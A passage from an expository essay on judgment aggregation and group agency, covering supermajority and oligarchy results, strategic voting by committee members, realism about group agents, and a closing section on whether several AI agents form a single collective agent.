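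Under a *supermajority rule*, members vote on every proposition, but the group accepts only those with enough support. To guarantee consistency, the required share must exceed (*k* − 1)/*k*, where *k* is the size of the largest minimally inconsistent set on the agenda. On our agenda *k* is 3, so a proposition needs more than two-thirds of the votes. If three propositions each had that much support, fewer than a third of the members would reject each one, so at least one member would accept all three. That is impossible if the three are jointly inconsistent and every member is consistent.

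Our three directors are each in the minority on one question, so no proposition has the required support of more than two-thirds, and the company believes nothing. On the seven-member board, five votes are enough, so the company accepts that demand will rise and that a rise would cause a shortage, but it has no view on whether there will be a shortage. Its beliefs are consistent but not *deductively closed*, because it does not accept everything that follows from them.

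The company could also accept whatever follows from the propositions that pass. It would then expect a shortage even though only three of its seven directors do. This would restore deductive closure but violate independence.

The longer the chain of reasoning, the higher the threshold has to be. The ten directors who voted on nine assumptions behind a business plan would need more than 90% support for each proposition. That means unanimity, so their nine-to-one votes would all fall short. List and Pettit warn that if a group can decide only when its members largely agree, it will usually be unable to get anything done.

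### Why oligarchies remain

In 2006, the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors criticized the theorems about judgments for requiring completeness, which he called a "strong and unnatural assumption" because neither people nor groups need a view on every question. Our company could reasonably wait for more evidence before deciding whether demand will rise. But Gärdenfors also proved that, on a rich enough agenda, giving up completeness still leaves a few members with special power.

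Dietrich and List, in *Judgment aggregation without full rationality*, strengthened this result and extended it to much simpler agendas. They drop completeness and require only that the group's judgments be deductively closed. They also require the rule to accept every profile, respect unanimity and treat all propositions alike (systematicity). On agendas like our board's, only *oligarchies* meet these conditions. Under an oligarchy, the group accepts exactly those propositions that every member of some fixed set of people accepts. On path-connected agendas, the result holds even if systematicity is weakened to independence.

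If Ana and Ben were the oligarchs, the company would believe that demand will rise, because they agree on that, and would have no other beliefs about capacity. Carla's opinions would make no difference. To treat its directors equally, the company has to make all of them oligarchs. It then accepts only what they all accept, which in this case is nothing.

The proof is nearly the same as the one that shrank a winning coalition to a single person. The last step of that proof used completeness, which forced the group to side with one of the last two people whenever they disagreed about a proposition. A group that can suspend judgment doesn't have to side with either, so the coalition may stop shrinking while it still has several members. Supermajority rules that require less than unanimity avoid the result only because a group using them sometimes fails to accept what follows from its beliefs.

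A similar result holds for preferences. Arrow required the group's indifference to be transitive as well as its strict preferences, which might be too strong. A person can be indifferent between each cup of coffee in a long series and the next, which differs by one grain of sugar, but still prefer the first cup to the last. *Social Choice and the Arrow Conditions* (Gibbard 2014), which had circulated since the late 1960s, shows that if only strict preference has to be transitive and Arrow's other conditions hold, the group must have what Gibbard calls a "liberum veto oligarchy". The name comes from the old Polish parliament, where a single deputy could block a decision.

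When all the oligarchs prefer one option to another, so does the group. When they disagree, each can veto a group preference that goes against their own, so the group prefers neither option. Suppose Ana and Ben are the oligarchs and the directors' preferences form the original circle, in which Ana ranks the options build, buy, pay out and Ben ranks them buy, pay out, build. The company then prefers buying to paying out, but is indifferent between building and each of the others. It avoids a cycle, but only by ignoring Carla's preferences. If all three directors had a veto, the company would be indifferent between all three options. On a board of ten where everyone had a veto, one director who preferred buying to building could stop the company from preferring building, even if the other nine preferred it.

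Gibbard traces Arrow's impossibility mainly to the combination of independence and *fixity*, the requirement that a single group preference determine what the group chooses from any set of options. A group could drop fixity instead. Our board could treat its three options as tied when all are available, and take a majority vote when only two are. But suppose it chose to build and then learned that buying was no longer possible. It would then vote to pay out its cash, although it had lost only an option it hadn't chosen. Nobody could predict what the company would do without knowing exactly which options it had.

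### Rejecting what everyone wants

Premise-based voting can produce a conclusion that every member rejects. The workers who considered giving up a pay rise all opposed doing so, although each of the conditions that would have justified it had majority support. Nehring (2005), in *The (Im)Possibility of a Paretian Rational*, asks whether a better rule for deciding the premises could prevent this.

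A group can sometimes avoid approving a proposal that every member would reject. If approval depends on three conditions all holding, the group can require more than two-thirds of its members to accept each one. If all three pass, at least one member must accept all of them and would therefore approve the proposal.

Other decisions are harder. Suppose the company will build a plant if at least two of four criteria hold.

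| | Cheap site | Growing demand | Skilled workers | Government grant | Build? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Carla | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | No | No | No | ? |

Every director thinks the plant meets two criteria, but they don't all choose the same two, and a majority accepts only one criterion. If the company reasons from its majority judgments, it will reject a plant that all its directors want. Requiring unanimity for each criterion gives the same result.

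If the company accepted a criterion whenever at least one director did, that would solve this case but create the opposite problem. If Ana accepted only the first criterion, Ben only the second and Carla only the third, the company would accept all three and build a plant that none of them wanted.

Nehring proves that different thresholds for different criteria would not help either. He assumes that the group decides each premise separately, that extra support never counts against a premise, and that the group accepts or rejects a premise whenever all its members do. Suppose there are at least four criteria, and a decision requires meeting a set number of them, more than one but fewer than all. Then every rule except a dictatorship overrules a unanimous group for some combination of members' views. The same holds for any decision based on at least five premises, if more support for a premise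 can only help the decision and no single premise is either necessary or sufficient for it.

Whether this is a serious drawback depends on why the group needs reasons. Nehring argues that the Pareto principle is compelling when members have a personal interest in the outcome, but not when they share responsibility for a decision. If Ana, Ben and Carla own the company and care only about whether it builds the plant, it is hard to justify refusing what they all want. But a panel of judges owes the parties a decision based on the law. The judges may also care about the precedents they set on each issue, so they may not all want to reverse the panel's decision even if they all disagree with the verdict.

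### Comparing strengths of preference

Arrow's theorem concerns rules that use only members' rankings. Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that also using how strongly members prefer each option removes the impossibility, but only if we can compare one person's strength of preference with another's.

Measuring each person's preferences on a separate scale is not enough to avoid Arrow's result. Under independence, the group's ranking of building against buying can depend only on how the directors value those two options. If Ana's scale has an arbitrary zero and unit, we can turn her two numbers into any other two numbers in the same order without changing what they mean. Her numbers therefore show only which option she prefers, which is the information Arrow's rankings already contain.

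If the scales are comparable, the company can add up the numbers. The following values fit the rankings that produced the original cycle.

| | Build | Buy | Pay out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 10 | 6 |
| Carla | 3 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 13 | 14 | 16 |
| Total if Ana's numbers are doubled | 23 | 18 | 16 |

The totals give the company a consistent ranking, with paying out first. If every director prefers one option to another, so does the company. No director is a dictator, and the company's ranking of any two options depends only on the directors' values for those two. But doubling Ana's numbers reverses the company's ranking, even though her preferences stay the same.

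The company therefore has to know how much a gain to Ana matters compared with a gain to Ben. Watching how each chooses between lotteries would not reveal this, because someone whose numbers were all twice as large would make the same choices. Asking them would encourage Ana to exaggerate. The board could set everyone's scale from 0 for their worst option to 10 for their best, as in the table. But Ana's numbers for building and buying would then depend on the other options, which violates independence again.

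Some rules need less information than adding up does. The company could rank options by how well off the worst-off person would be under each. It would then have to compare people's levels of well-being, but not the size of their gains and losses. Owners who care only about their profits can more easily compare their gains in money. These comparisons don't help with contradictory beliefs, because the strength of Ana's desire for a new plant is not evidence that demand will rise.

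### Checking the group's record

Pettit argues that a group with a purpose must *collectivise reason*, which means applying the standards of rationality to the group's own judgments and not just to each member's. The group does this by comparing each new judgment with its earlier ones and revising one of them if they conflict.

A group can contradict itself even if each of its votes is consistent, as the party did when it voted on taxes and spending at different times. Restricting the members' views at each meeting would not prevent this. Suppose our board votes on *p* in March, on "if *p* then *q*" in June, and on *q* in September. At the first two meetings all three directors hold Ana's views, so the company unanimously accepts that demand will rise and that a rise would cause a shortage. Over the summer orders fall, and all three adopt Carla's views. In September they unanimously deny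 that there will be a shortage. The directors agreed completely at every meeting, which is a stronger condition than unidimensional alignment, but the company's record still contains a contradiction. To remove it, the company has to withdraw its March forecast.

A rule that always gave priority to earlier decisions would make things worse here, because it would require the company to expect a shortage that none of its directors now expects. But Pettit argues that a group can't always resolve conflicts by abandoning its past judgments either, because nobody could then take its commitments seriously. He thinks a group will usually have to accept what its earlier judgments imply, although it can sometimes revoke one. He also allows that a group may occasionally live with an inconsistency, openly or in secret.

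The group still has to decide what to revise. When our original board discovers its contradiction, Ana wants to change the company's view on *q*, Ben its view on "if *p* then *q*", and Carla its view on *p*. Each wants to reverse the vote they lost, so a vote on what to revise would end in a three-way tie. Further discussion might produce an agreement, especially if one of the earlier judgments has turned out to be wrong.

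Otherwise, List and Pettit suggest, a group could authorise one person, or a few, to decide how to resolve such conflicts, and let the other members appeal against the decision. They think company directors already do something like this for shareholders, who can revolt if they dislike the result. This arrangement gives some members more power than others, but if they can use it only to resolve contradictions, the group can still follow its majority the rest of the time.

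The last table compares restricting the members with the alternatives.

| Route | Condition dropped | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Restricting the domain | Universal domain | The group may have to exclude reasonable views, and its record can still become inconsistent over time |
| Premise-based voting | Independence | The choice of premises matters, and the group can overrule a unanimous view |
| Sequential voting | Independence | Whoever sets the order can influence the result |
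| Distance-based rules | Independence | Ties can occur, and related propositions can change the result |
| Conclusion-based voting | Completeness | The group has no reasons for its conclusion |
| Supermajority rules | Completeness and deductive closure | Small minorities can prevent the group from forming a view |
| Incomplete but deductively closed judgments | Completeness | A few members decide, or everyone has a veto |
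| Transitive strict preference only | Transitive indifference | A few members decide, or everyone has a veto |
| Comparable strengths of preference | The limit to information about rankings | The group needs a common scale for its members' gains or well-being |
| Collectivising reason | Independence, and equal treatment if a few people decide | The group has to keep a record and choose which judgments to revise |

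## Whether the resulting attitudes belong to the group

A company can keep its beliefs and goals consistent by restricting its members' views, or by using a rule that sometimes overrides a majority. Either way, one might object that the company has no beliefs of its own, and that talk of what it believes is only shorthand for what its directors think and do. Philosophers who take this view are *eliminativists* about group agency. *Realists* hold that some groups are agents, and that we can't fully explain what those groups do without treating them as agents.

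### The argument for real group agents

List and Pettit set out the best-known case for realism in their book *Group Agency* (2011). They combine the functional definition of an agent with a test from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Taking the *intentional stance* towards a system means working out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, then expecting it to act accordingly. If this is the best way to predict the system's behaviour, the system is an agent. List and Pettit also accept a principle of parsimony, on which we should attribute no more of a mind to a system than we need to explain what it does. They therefore have to show that looking at the members is not enough to explain what a group does.

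The theorems about judgments imply that a group that accepts every profile can't always stay consistent if it bases its view on each question only on its members' views on that question. It must sometimes hold a view that most or even all of its members reject. Two groups whose members think exactly alike can also reach different views if they vote by different procedures. With our original board's votes, the company expects a shortage under premise-based voting but denies that there will be one under conclusion-based voting. So we can't tell what the company believes from the directors' opinions alone. List and Pettit conclude from this that group agents have a "surprising degree of autonomy". They compare members to neurons. A person could not have made a decision without her neurons, but we don't explain the decision by describing them.

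They accept that everything a group does depends on how its members behave and have organised themselves, so its "autonomy" is more limited than the word suggests. If we know the directors' votes and the company's rule for combining them, we can work out the company's judgment on every question. But we can't work out its judgment on one question from the directors' views on that question alone.

*Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency* (Townsend 2013) raises a puzzle about how a group mind could begin. On Pettit's account, people become a group agent by undertaking to reason as a group, but it is hard to see how they could do that unless they were already an agent. The puzzle largely doesn't arise for an aligned group, because its majority judgments at any one time are consistent without anyone undertaking to reason as a group. But those judgments also lack the inconsistency from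 which List and Pettit infer that there is a group mind.

### When the group agrees with its median member

On the five-member board that ran from optimistic to pessimistic, the company accepted exactly what Ana accepted, because she was the median member. This makes it easy to say what the company believes. But if Ana's judgments and the voting rule explain everything the company does, parsimony gives us no reason to suppose the company also has a mind. Moen (2021) notes in *Eliminating Group Agency* that an aligned group's attitudes reduce to those of its members. List and Pettit don't rest their case on such groups, since they see no good reason to expect alignment even on a panel of experts.

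One reply is that the median member can change. Suppose Emma retires from the board and Fay, who agrees with Ben, takes her seat. The order is now Ben, Dan, Fay, Ana, Carla. Fay is in the middle, so the company stops expecting a shortage, although Ana still expects one. If Ana had retired instead, and her successor had shared her views, the company would still have expected a shortage. So the company's beliefs are not the same as Ana's.

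An eliminativist can accept all this. The height of a city's tallest building is always the height of some particular building, though not always the same one. Similarly, the company's view is always the view of whichever director is in the middle, and we can work it out from the directors' views and the rule alone.

Under some restrictions, the group's attitudes can differ as a whole from those of every member. With four investment levels, our board had single-peaked preferences but reached a ranking that none of its directors held. When the directors lined up in different orders on capacity and on borrowing, the company agreed with Ana about one and with Ben about the other. But the company still held the majority's view on each pair of options and on each proposition, so an eliminativist could easily explain its attitudes.

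Another reply is that descriptions of the group remain useful. A supplier who reads that the company expects a shortage can predict that it will order more machines, without knowing who the directors are or which of them is in the middle. The same prediction would hold for many different boards. Such descriptions also help us assign responsibility. Andric (2014) recounts in *Can groups be autonomous rational agents?* that List and Pettit consider some groups fit to bear moral responsibility. If ten successive boards keep a harmful policy in place, no single director may deserve much of the blame, but the company has the power to change the policy and the money to compensate its victims.

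These replies show that an aligned company can have beliefs in the functional sense. Its forecast guides what it does, outlasts particular directors and gives outsiders something to hold it to. But the replies don't show that the forecast is anything more than the product of the directors' views and a rule for combining them. The group-level description might still be preferable for its simplicity when the supplier knows the forecast and not the votes, but someone who knows the votes doesn't need it.

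### Rules or rationality

Flanagan (2017), in *What do aggregation results really reveal about group agency?*, accepts the theorems but denies that they support irreducible group minds. He calls an intention *rule-determined* if it follows from members' attitudes by a rule such as majority voting. The theorems imply that the intentions we ordinarily attribute to groups can't all be both rational and rule-determined. List and Pettit assume that they are all rational and conclude that some are not rule-determined. But we could instead assume that they are all rule-determined and conclude that some are not rational.

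Flanagan prefers this second conclusion because of how we find out what a group intends. A prime minister's spokesman relies on what she has told him about her decision, and she knows her own mind in a way that nobody else can. A company can inform its spokesman only through other people. He has to find out how the directors voted, and he can turn their votes into a company decision only if he knows the rule for combining them. Flanagan infers that we can identify a group's intention only if a rule determines it.

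List and Pettit suggest that a group could resolve a contradiction by taking a straw vote on which judgment to revise, and they don't count this as following a rule. Flanagan replies that this procedure is another rule. Groups seldom use it, and the vote on what to revise could itself produce a cycle.

Flanagan finds support in the way we talk about courts. In *National Mutual Insurance Co. v. Tidewater Transfer Co.* (1949), five of the nine justices of the US Supreme Court upheld a federal law, but on two grounds, each of which a majority of the court rejected. Justice Felix Frankfurter complained in dissent that "conflicting minorities in combination bring to pass a result". Lawyers still say that the court decided to uphold the law. They are more reluctant to attribute an intention to a group whose majority preferences form a cycle. Flanagan concludes that a group's intentions must be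 transitive but need not fit its beliefs.

Flanagan's claim about how we identify intentions seems too strong. If an airline keeps buying fuel in advance, we can infer that it expects prices to rise without knowing how anyone voted. Flanagan thinks behaviour gives us too little evidence to identify a specific decision, such as an offer of a contract. We can identify one from a signed offer, though. We have to know who may sign for the company, but not how the directors' opinions led to the signature. A rule may still have determined the decision, even if we never learn what the rule was.

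When a board is aligned and has an odd number of members, majority voting determines the company's judgments and keeps them consistent. Restricting the members in this way lets the company satisfy both Flanagan's demand for a rule and List and Pettit's demand for rationality, but its attitudes are then reducible to its members'.

### A vote that misreporting changes

Moen disputes List and Pettit's claim that the group's procedure gives it control over its own attitudes, because members know the procedure and can vote with it in mind.

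His main example, which Dietrich and List also use, is a university committee that must grant tenure if a candidate is good at both research and teaching, and refuse it otherwise. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla are on the committee and honestly hold these views.

| | Good researcher | Good teacher | Grant tenure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
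| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If everyone votes honestly under premise-based voting, the candidate passes both tests by two votes to one and gets tenure. But suppose Ben and Carla care only about the verdict. Ben can vote that the research is poor, although he thinks it is good, and Carla can vote that the teaching is poor, although she thinks it is good.

| | Votes for research | Votes for teaching | Verdict |
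|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | Grant |
| Only Ben misreports | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 | Refuse |
| Only Carla misreports | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | Refuse |
| Both misreport | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 | Refuse |

The two members who oppose tenure never get a worse verdict by voting against the candidate on both questions, and sometimes get a better one. If both vote this way, the committee refuses tenure, just as it would if it voted directly on tenure. Dietrich and List prove that premise-based and conclusion-based voting are strategically equivalent in this way when all members care only about the conclusion.

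This matters for realism because List and Pettit relied on the fact that the same opinions can lead to different group attitudes under different rules. Moen argues that this difference disappears once members vote strategically, so their aims explain the result, not the group's procedure. He says the same of members who care about the reasons. Under premise-based voting they vote honestly, and the candidate gets tenure. If the committee voted on the conclusion, he expects Ben and Carla would support tenure so that the committee would accept their favourable judgments of her research and teaching.

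That last step is doubtful. Ben thinks the research is good and the teaching is poor. If he votes for tenure, the committee endorses both the research and the teaching. He would gain from this only if he cared more about the committee being right about the research than about the teaching. People who care about all the reasons may therefore still reach different results under different rules, as List and Pettit claimed.

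In *Groups as fictional agents*, Moen (2023) adds that whoever sets the agenda can also control the outcome. If Ben wants our company to deny that there will be a shortage, he can have it vote only on that question. If he mainly wants it to accept that demand will rise, he can have it vote on the premises. Ben's aims can then explain the company's judgments, even if every other director votes honestly.

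### When a group denies what all its members believe

Strategic voting can also make a group get its facts wrong. In one of Moen's examples, a three-member party will support cuts in greenhouse gas emissions if it accepts that emissions cause global warming, that cuts won't harm the economy, and that cuts won't intolerably restrict individual liberty. All three members believe that emissions cause warming. One member also accepts the other two claims, but another rejects the claim about the economy and the third rejects the claim about liberty.

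Honest voting on the premises would commit the party to the cuts. The two members who oppose the cuts don't know exactly how the others will vote, so to be safe they vote against all three premises. The party therefore denies that emissions cause warming, although every member believes they do.

If a person denied something so obvious, we would look for misleading evidence or something that kept her from getting the facts. Here the evidence was available and everyone had understood it, so to explain the party's mistake we have to look at why its members voted as they did. Moen concludes that the intentional stance fails in such cases, because List and Pettit expect members to be their group's "eyes and ears", but these members have deliberately misinformed it.

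The example shows that a group can be bad at forming true beliefs for a reason that has no close parallel in individuals, but the party may still have a belief about warming. If it goes on to oppose every climate bill and cut climate research from its programme, its official view guides its conduct, and voters can use that view to predict what it will do next. Its members had a reason to misreport only because they expected the party to act on the result. Moen could treat the official view as just another fact about the members' surroundings, but he would still need that fact for his explanation.

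The damage strategic voting does to a group's agency depends on how often it happens. A group that regularly denied what its members knew would soon become hard to interpret, but one that did so only on a few divisive questions might be no worse an agent than a person who deceives himself about a few subjects.

### Pettit's case against treating groups as fictions

Pettit (2014), in *Group Agents are Not Expressive, Pragmatic or Theoretical Fictions*, defends realism against three views of what we are doing when we talk about group agents. Moen describes the views and Pettit's replies as follows:

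- *Expressive fiction*: the talk is a metaphor, as when people say that the bond market is nervous. Pettit accepts this about the bond market but not about organised groups that can form and act on attitudes of their own.
- *Pragmatic fiction*: the agency really belongs to whoever speaks for the group. Thomas Hobbes held that a group could speak through one person or through the majority of an assembly. Pettit replies that a majority can contradict itself, so the group can't always borrow a consistent voice from it.
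- *Theoretical fiction*: the group is only a modelling device, like the states in many theories of international relations. Pettit replies that if we can reliably interpret a group as an agent, there is nothing fictional about its agency.

If a group's members are aligned, Pettit can't use his reply to Hobbes, because the majority does have a consistent voice. But his reply to the third view becomes stronger, since a group that never contradicts itself is easier to interpret. Realism about aligned groups therefore has to rest on how they behave, not on the impossibility theorems. List is more cautious than Pettit about inferring agency from behaviour. Moen reports that List takes successful interpretation as a good indication that a group is an agent, without saying that it is conclusive.

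Moen thinks the comparison with neurons fails because neurons have no aims of their own, whereas a committee member can mislead the committee to get a decision they prefer. He argues that even if we can interpret a group as an agent, we understand its behaviour better by looking at its members' aims. On this view, group agency is a fiction that stops being useful when members have reason to mislead the group. Realists therefore need to know when members have no such reason.

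### When honesty pays

In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved a theorem about voting rules that choose a single winner from any profile of rankings, when at least three options could win. Under any such rule, either one member is a dictator or someone can sometimes get a result she prefers by misreporting her ranking.

Like Arrow's theorem, this result depends on universal domain, and it does not hold when preferences are single-peaked. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla would ideally invest 2, 4 and 9 million, and each likes other figures less the further they are from that ideal. If the company averages the figures they report, honest reports give 5 million. But Carla can still gain by reporting 21 million, which raises the average to the 9 million she wants.

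If the company takes the median instead, honest reports give 4 million. Carla can't raise it by exaggerating because she is already above the median. She could move it only by reporting less than 4 million, which would lower it. Ana wants a lower figure, but she could only raise the median. Ben already has his favourite, so nobody can gain by lying.

Hervé Moulin showed in 1980 that, when preferences are single-peaked, a rule that uses only members' reported favourites, treats members equally and never rewards a misreport must take the median of those favourites together with some figures fixed in advance. For example, a cautious company could add two fixed votes for zero to its three directors' reports, which would make the median the smallest sum that any director favours.

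Median rules avoid Moen's objection when the options lie along a single line, because members have no reason to mislead the group about what they want. But they don't remove the redundancy, since the company's figure is always either some director's favourite or one of the fixed figures.

### False reports that break the restriction

Single-peakedness gives less protection if the directors vote on the options two at a time. On our original investment board, Ana ranked the options low, middle, high; Ben ranked them middle, high, low; and Carla ranked them high, middle, low. Suppose the board votes between low and middle, then between the winner and high. If everyone votes honestly, middle wins both votes.

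Now suppose Carla votes for low in the first round, as if she thought the middle figure was the worst. Low beats middle with her and Ana's votes, and then high, Carla's favourite, beats low with her and Ben's votes. The directors' reported preferences were not single-peaked, although their real preferences were.

The company could prevent this by asking each director for a single figure and taking the median. Carla's ballot would then always fit the restriction, but her real preferences might not. If she really ranked the options high, low, middle, an honest report would give the company the middle figure, which she likes least. She could get low investment instead by reporting low as her favourite. The median rule removes the incentive to misreport only if the members' actual preferences have a single peak.

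### Honest judgments

In judgment aggregation, Dietrich and List distinguish opportunities to manipulate a vote from incentives to do so. They call a rule *manipulable* if someone who disagrees with the group about a proposition could sometimes change the group's judgment to match hers by misreporting her judgments, perhaps on other propositions. Whether she has an incentive to do this depends on what she cares about.

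They prove a counterpart of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem for path-connected agendas. On such an agenda, a rule must be a dictatorship if it accepts every profile, always gives complete and consistent judgments, can never be manipulated, and leaves both answers possible on every question that logic doesn't settle. Moen applies this result to connected propositions in general. It covers the tenure committee's agenda, but it doesn't cover one of his own examples, our board's agenda of *p*, "if *p* then *q*" and *q*.

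The rule we gave this board earlier requires unanimity to accept *p* or to reject either of the other two propositions. Nobody can manipulate it, because it satisfies independence and monotonicity. But it has a serious drawback, since under it the company expected a shortage for a reason no director accepted.

Unidimensional alignment is a more attractive solution. Dietrich and List note that nobody can manipulate majority voting when members are aligned. But their definition of manipulation covers only false reports that leave the profile within the rule's domain, so it excludes any lie that destroys the alignment. Here is a board on which such a lie succeeds.

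| | *p* | if *p* then *q* | *q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Carla, if honest | No | Yes | Yes |
| Carla, if she misreports | No | Yes | No |

If Carla is honest, Ana is in the middle and the company accepts all three propositions. If Carla says there will be no shortage, the majority accepts the first two and rejects the third, which is a contradiction. Majority voting alone gives her nothing she wanted, because the majority still accepts *p*. But the company now needs a way to resolve the contradiction.

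Suppose the company uses a sequential priority rule that takes "if *p* then *q*" first, then *q*, and finally *p*. It accepts that a rise in demand would cause a shortage and denies that there will be a shortage, so it has to conclude that demand will not rise. Carla has got the company to adopt her view of demand, but it now denies a shortage that she expects. She may think this worthwhile if the demand forecast matters more to her.

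The company can't easily design a ballot paper that blocks this lie, because Carla's false answers cause trouble only in combination with Ana's and Ben's. It could adopt a product domain that bars every director from giving Carla's set of answers, so that no false report could take the board outside its domain. But a director who honestly held the forbidden views would have to misreport them or leave.

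Even this protects the company only if its directors want it to share their beliefs. Dietrich and List imagine the owner of an oil company who believes that carbon dioxide emissions cause global warming. He wants his group to deny this, because taxes on emissions will rise if the group endorses it. A vote on that single question would give him a reason to lie, even though a group can't contradict itself by answering only that question. Restricting what members believe can't solve this problem, because it comes from what they want the group to say.

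List and Pettit suggest encouraging members to approve of honest voting and disapprove of strategic voting. Moen accepts that if members preferred honesty on every question, the group's procedure would make a difference and realists would be right. But he argues that social approval would produce this preference only if members knew one another's real opinions, wanted one another's approval, and got it for being honest. He doubts the last condition, since a majority may benefit from a lie. On the tenure committee, Ben would have little reason to criticise Carla for a lie that helped him get the verdict he wanted.

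### Saying that an organisation knew or intended something

When people say that a company knew its product was dangerous, they may mean that many of its staff knew, or that the company had adopted this belief and was acting on it. If the members are aligned and vote honestly, the group believes whatever a majority of them believe, so evidence of what most directors thought is also evidence of what the company thought.

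The two meanings give different results for Moen's political party, where all three members knew that emissions cause warming but the party's official view was that they don't. If we looked only at official views, a group could escape blame by voting to deny inconvenient facts. To judge how far the party is to blame, we also have to ask what its members knew and why they voted as they did. The party may still bear some responsibility, since it chose a procedure that let two members suppress a fact all three knew.

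An organisation may also fail to form a belief even though its members have the necessary information between them. Suppose the sales department knows that demand will rise and the finance department knows that a rise would cause a shortage, but nobody has put the two facts together. On the functional account, the company doesn't know that there will be a shortage, because nothing in it leads it to prepare for one. We might still say that it should have known. Restricting members' views wouldn't help, because the members haven't considered the question.

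With intentions, it matters whether we ask what a group decided or why. If the tenure committee votes directly on the verdict, it clearly intends to refuse tenure. But it doesn't refuse because of the candidate's research or her teaching, since a majority thinks each is good. Flanagan describes this kind of intention, which a group can have without beliefs to support it. If the candidate sues and the case depends on the committee's reasons, the court will have to look at Ben's and Carla's reasons separately.

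Suppose Carla comes to think that the teaching is poor too. The committee is then aligned, with Ben in the middle. A majority thinks the research is good, the teaching is poor and the candidate should not get tenure. We can then say that the committee refused the candidate tenure because of her teaching, and Ben's notes would be good evidence of its reasons.

Such evidence may not apply to other subjects. On the board that judged both capacity and borrowing, Ana was the median member on capacity and Ben was the median member on borrowing. A memo in which Ana explained her views would be a good guide to why the company expected a shortage, but anyone who used it to work out whether the company expected to borrow would get the wrong answer.

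## Collectives of AI systems

Developers increasingly give one task to several AI agents, which exchange messages, divide up the work and sometimes vote on the result. If such a group has to act on its members' combined views, it faces the same problem as our board. It also raises a question that first came up with companies, which is when to treat something that isn't human as an agent.

In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), List argues that companies and AI systems can both meet his functional definition of an agent. The usual tests for each are also similar, because Turing's test for machine intelligence and Dennett's test for agency both depend only on behaviour. A machine passes Turing's test if an observer can't tell its behaviour from a human's. List also suggests that group agency is a special case of artificial intelligence.

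His realism about group agents rests on the claim that we can't explain what firms and states do without treating them as agents. This claim is less clearly true of a group of AI agents, because its developers can often read every message the agents exchange and may be able to explain the group's behaviour without mentioning its goals.

List thinks regulators should allow autonomous systems to make high-stakes decisions only if the systems can act as moral agents or someone else has agreed to take on the liability. To apply this condition when several AI systems make a decision together, we first have to know whether they form one agent or many.

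### A test for collective agency

In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) worry that several simple AI systems could form an agent with goals that none of them has, without anyone intending it. They propose a way to tell when this has happened.

Suppose a shop uses one AI system to set prices and another to order stock. We could describe the two systems separately, or we could describe the shop as a single agent that chooses prices and stock together to maximise profit. We can test the second description in four steps:

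1. Model the two systems in detail, including how each would change its behaviour if costs, demand or the other system changed.
2. Build a simpler model in which one agent makes both decisions and always does what is best for its goal.
3. Specify how each change to the detailed model, such as a rise in the supplier's prices, translates into a change to the simpler one.
4. Check that the two models predict the same results after every change that the translation covers.

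If the supplier raises its prices, the first system might charge customers more while the second keeps ordering as much stock as before. A profit-maximising agent would not let unsold goods pile up, so treating the shop as a single agent would predict its behaviour wrongly. Usually making a profit is not enough to show that the shop is a single agent, because two systems that ignore each other could make a profit by luck until something changed.

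Any system would pass if we could choose its goal freely, since nothing a system does is irrational if it doesn't care about the outcome. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call an agent *non-trivial* only if its way of choosing differs between at least two situations.

### An actor and a critic

The main example comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. One common design has two parts, neither of which aims at the reward itself. The *critic* predicts how much reward each action will bring and aims only to be accurate. The *actor* chooses an action, aiming only for a high prediction from the critic.

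Suppose going left has a 20% chance of reaching a good place and going right has a 70% chance. The program gets a reward 90% of the time in the good place and 10% of the time elsewhere. An accurate critic predicts a 26% chance of a reward for left (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) and 66% for right, so the actor goes right. If we swap the rewards of the two places, the critic's predictions change to 74% for left and 34% for right, and the actor goes left.

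An agent that wanted the reward would have made the same choices. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this holds for any probabilities, so the actor and critic together count as one agent that maximises reward. This explains why the program as a whole behaves as if it had an incentive to influence which place it reaches, even though a standard method for working out agents' incentives suggests that neither part has one.

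The proof covers a single decision with a perfectly accurate critic. The simpler model also leaves the critic out, so it can't be used to predict what would happen if someone tampered with the critic's predictions. Still, this is a group with a goal that neither member has, and that goal comes from the way each member depends on the other, not from combining their preferences.

### Why a shared goal is not enough

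In another of their examples, two agents each choose 0 or 1. Both get 2 points if they both choose 1, 1 point if they both choose 0, and nothing if they choose differently. They could settle on 0, because neither would gain by switching alone. A single agent making both choices would always pick 1 for both. The pair therefore doesn't count as one agent, even though its members want the same thing.

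Identical preferences satisfy every restriction that makes majority voting consistent. These two agents would vote unanimously for both to choose 1, but they act separately and never vote. A group therefore needs a way to act jointly on its goals, in addition to the restrictions on members' views that make those goals coherent. If each agent chose on the assumption that the other would adapt to its choice, both would choose 1, and the pair would count as one agent.

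Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that a group can't form a non-trivial agent if each member follows a rule that would stay the same whatever else changed in the system. The proof assumes that the simpler model preserves every distinction among the inputs to the group's decision, and that every change to the simpler model corresponds to a possible change in the detailed one.

For example, suppose a building's heating, lighting and ventilation follow fixed timetables that happen to minimise the electricity bill. The timetables would stay the same if electricity became cheapest at a different time of day, so the building is not an agent that tries to save money. The result gives little reassurance about AI agents that learn, because learning changes the rules they follow. Jørgensen and colleagues present the result as a first step towards a theory of when collective agents emerge.

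### Five countries vote on pollution

They then tested how well the one-agent model fits groups that vote. They simulated 1,000 citizens in five countries, each of which chooses how much to pollute. A citizen's utility is *aq* − *bq*² − *dQ*², where *q* is her country's pollution and *Q* is the world total. The first term represents the benefits of pollution at home, the second its rising costs, and the third the harm from pollution worldwide. *a*, *b* and *d* differ from citizen to citizen.

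The simulation compares three ways for a country to decide:

- Under the *Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism*, citizens report their whole utility functions, and the country chooses the level with the highest total utility. Payments between citizens make it worthwhile to report honestly.
- Under *median voting*, the country adopts the median of its citizens' favourite levels.
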